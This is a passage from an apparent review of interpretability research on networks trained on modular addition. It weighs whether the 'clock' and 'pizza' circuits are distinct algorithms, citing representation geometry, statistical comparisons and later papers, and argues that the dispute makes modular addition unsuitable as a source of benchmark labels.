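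McCracken and colleagues accept that the clock and pizza circuits can compute these features very differently. They compare this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue. So far, the disagreement is mainly about the level of detail, as with the two versions of Euclid's algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim: trained networks do not contain the clock's state where Zhong and colleagues expected it. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

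$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\psi).$$

If $\phi=\psi$ for every neuron, all the neurons with that frequency are weighted sums of two quantities, $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average, and they fill a disc. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are independent, the neurons depend on all four coordinates of the two input points, which form a torus. Neither case produces the clock's angle sum.

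In a group of same-frequency neurons from each of the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and both groups formed the disc. Across 703 trained models, neurons' preferred inputs were also distributed very similarly in transformers with constant and learnable attention. The distributions differed by about 0.02 to 0.03 on a standard statistical measure, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 between either kind of transformer and a network that learned the torus. Counting holes distinguishes a disc, which has none, from a circle, which has one loop, and a torus, which has two loops and an enclosed space. By this test, both kinds of transformer usually began with a disc and moved towards a circle in later layers.

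Some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own evidence conflicts with this conclusion. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' tests always distinguished the two kinds of transformer, but gradient symmetricity differed between them by 0.775 on the same statistical measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this distance small in their discussion, although they label it a very strong difference in their table. They also found that some neurons in networks with learnable attention combine the disc with a term that depends on $a+b$, much as the clock requires. Explaining over 99% of the variance does not rule out a role for such terms.

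They also put the disc and the torus in one class, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. For odd moduli, this projection discards only the order of the two numbers, which doesn't affect their sum. For a single frequency, both canonical correlations between the two codes are 1, while CKA is 0.71. The projection works in only one direction, so two networks related by it are not necessarily conjugate.

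Later papers do not agree on one description. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* concludes that these networks reach the same algorithmic and geometric solution across architectures and random seeds. Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites that paper but still describes clock and pizza as different solutions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats the clock as the mechanism a standard transformer learns.

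Modular addition is a poor source of labels for a benchmark because researchers disagree about which networks run the same algorithm. A measure that rates a network with constant attention and one with learnable attention as highly similar is wrong by Zhong and colleagues' classification and right by McCracken and colleagues'. The six permutation programs avoid the dispute about what each network computes, because Sun and Toneva wrote the programs before training the networks. Someone still has to decide, however, whether two different ways of checking a sorted list are one algorithm or two.
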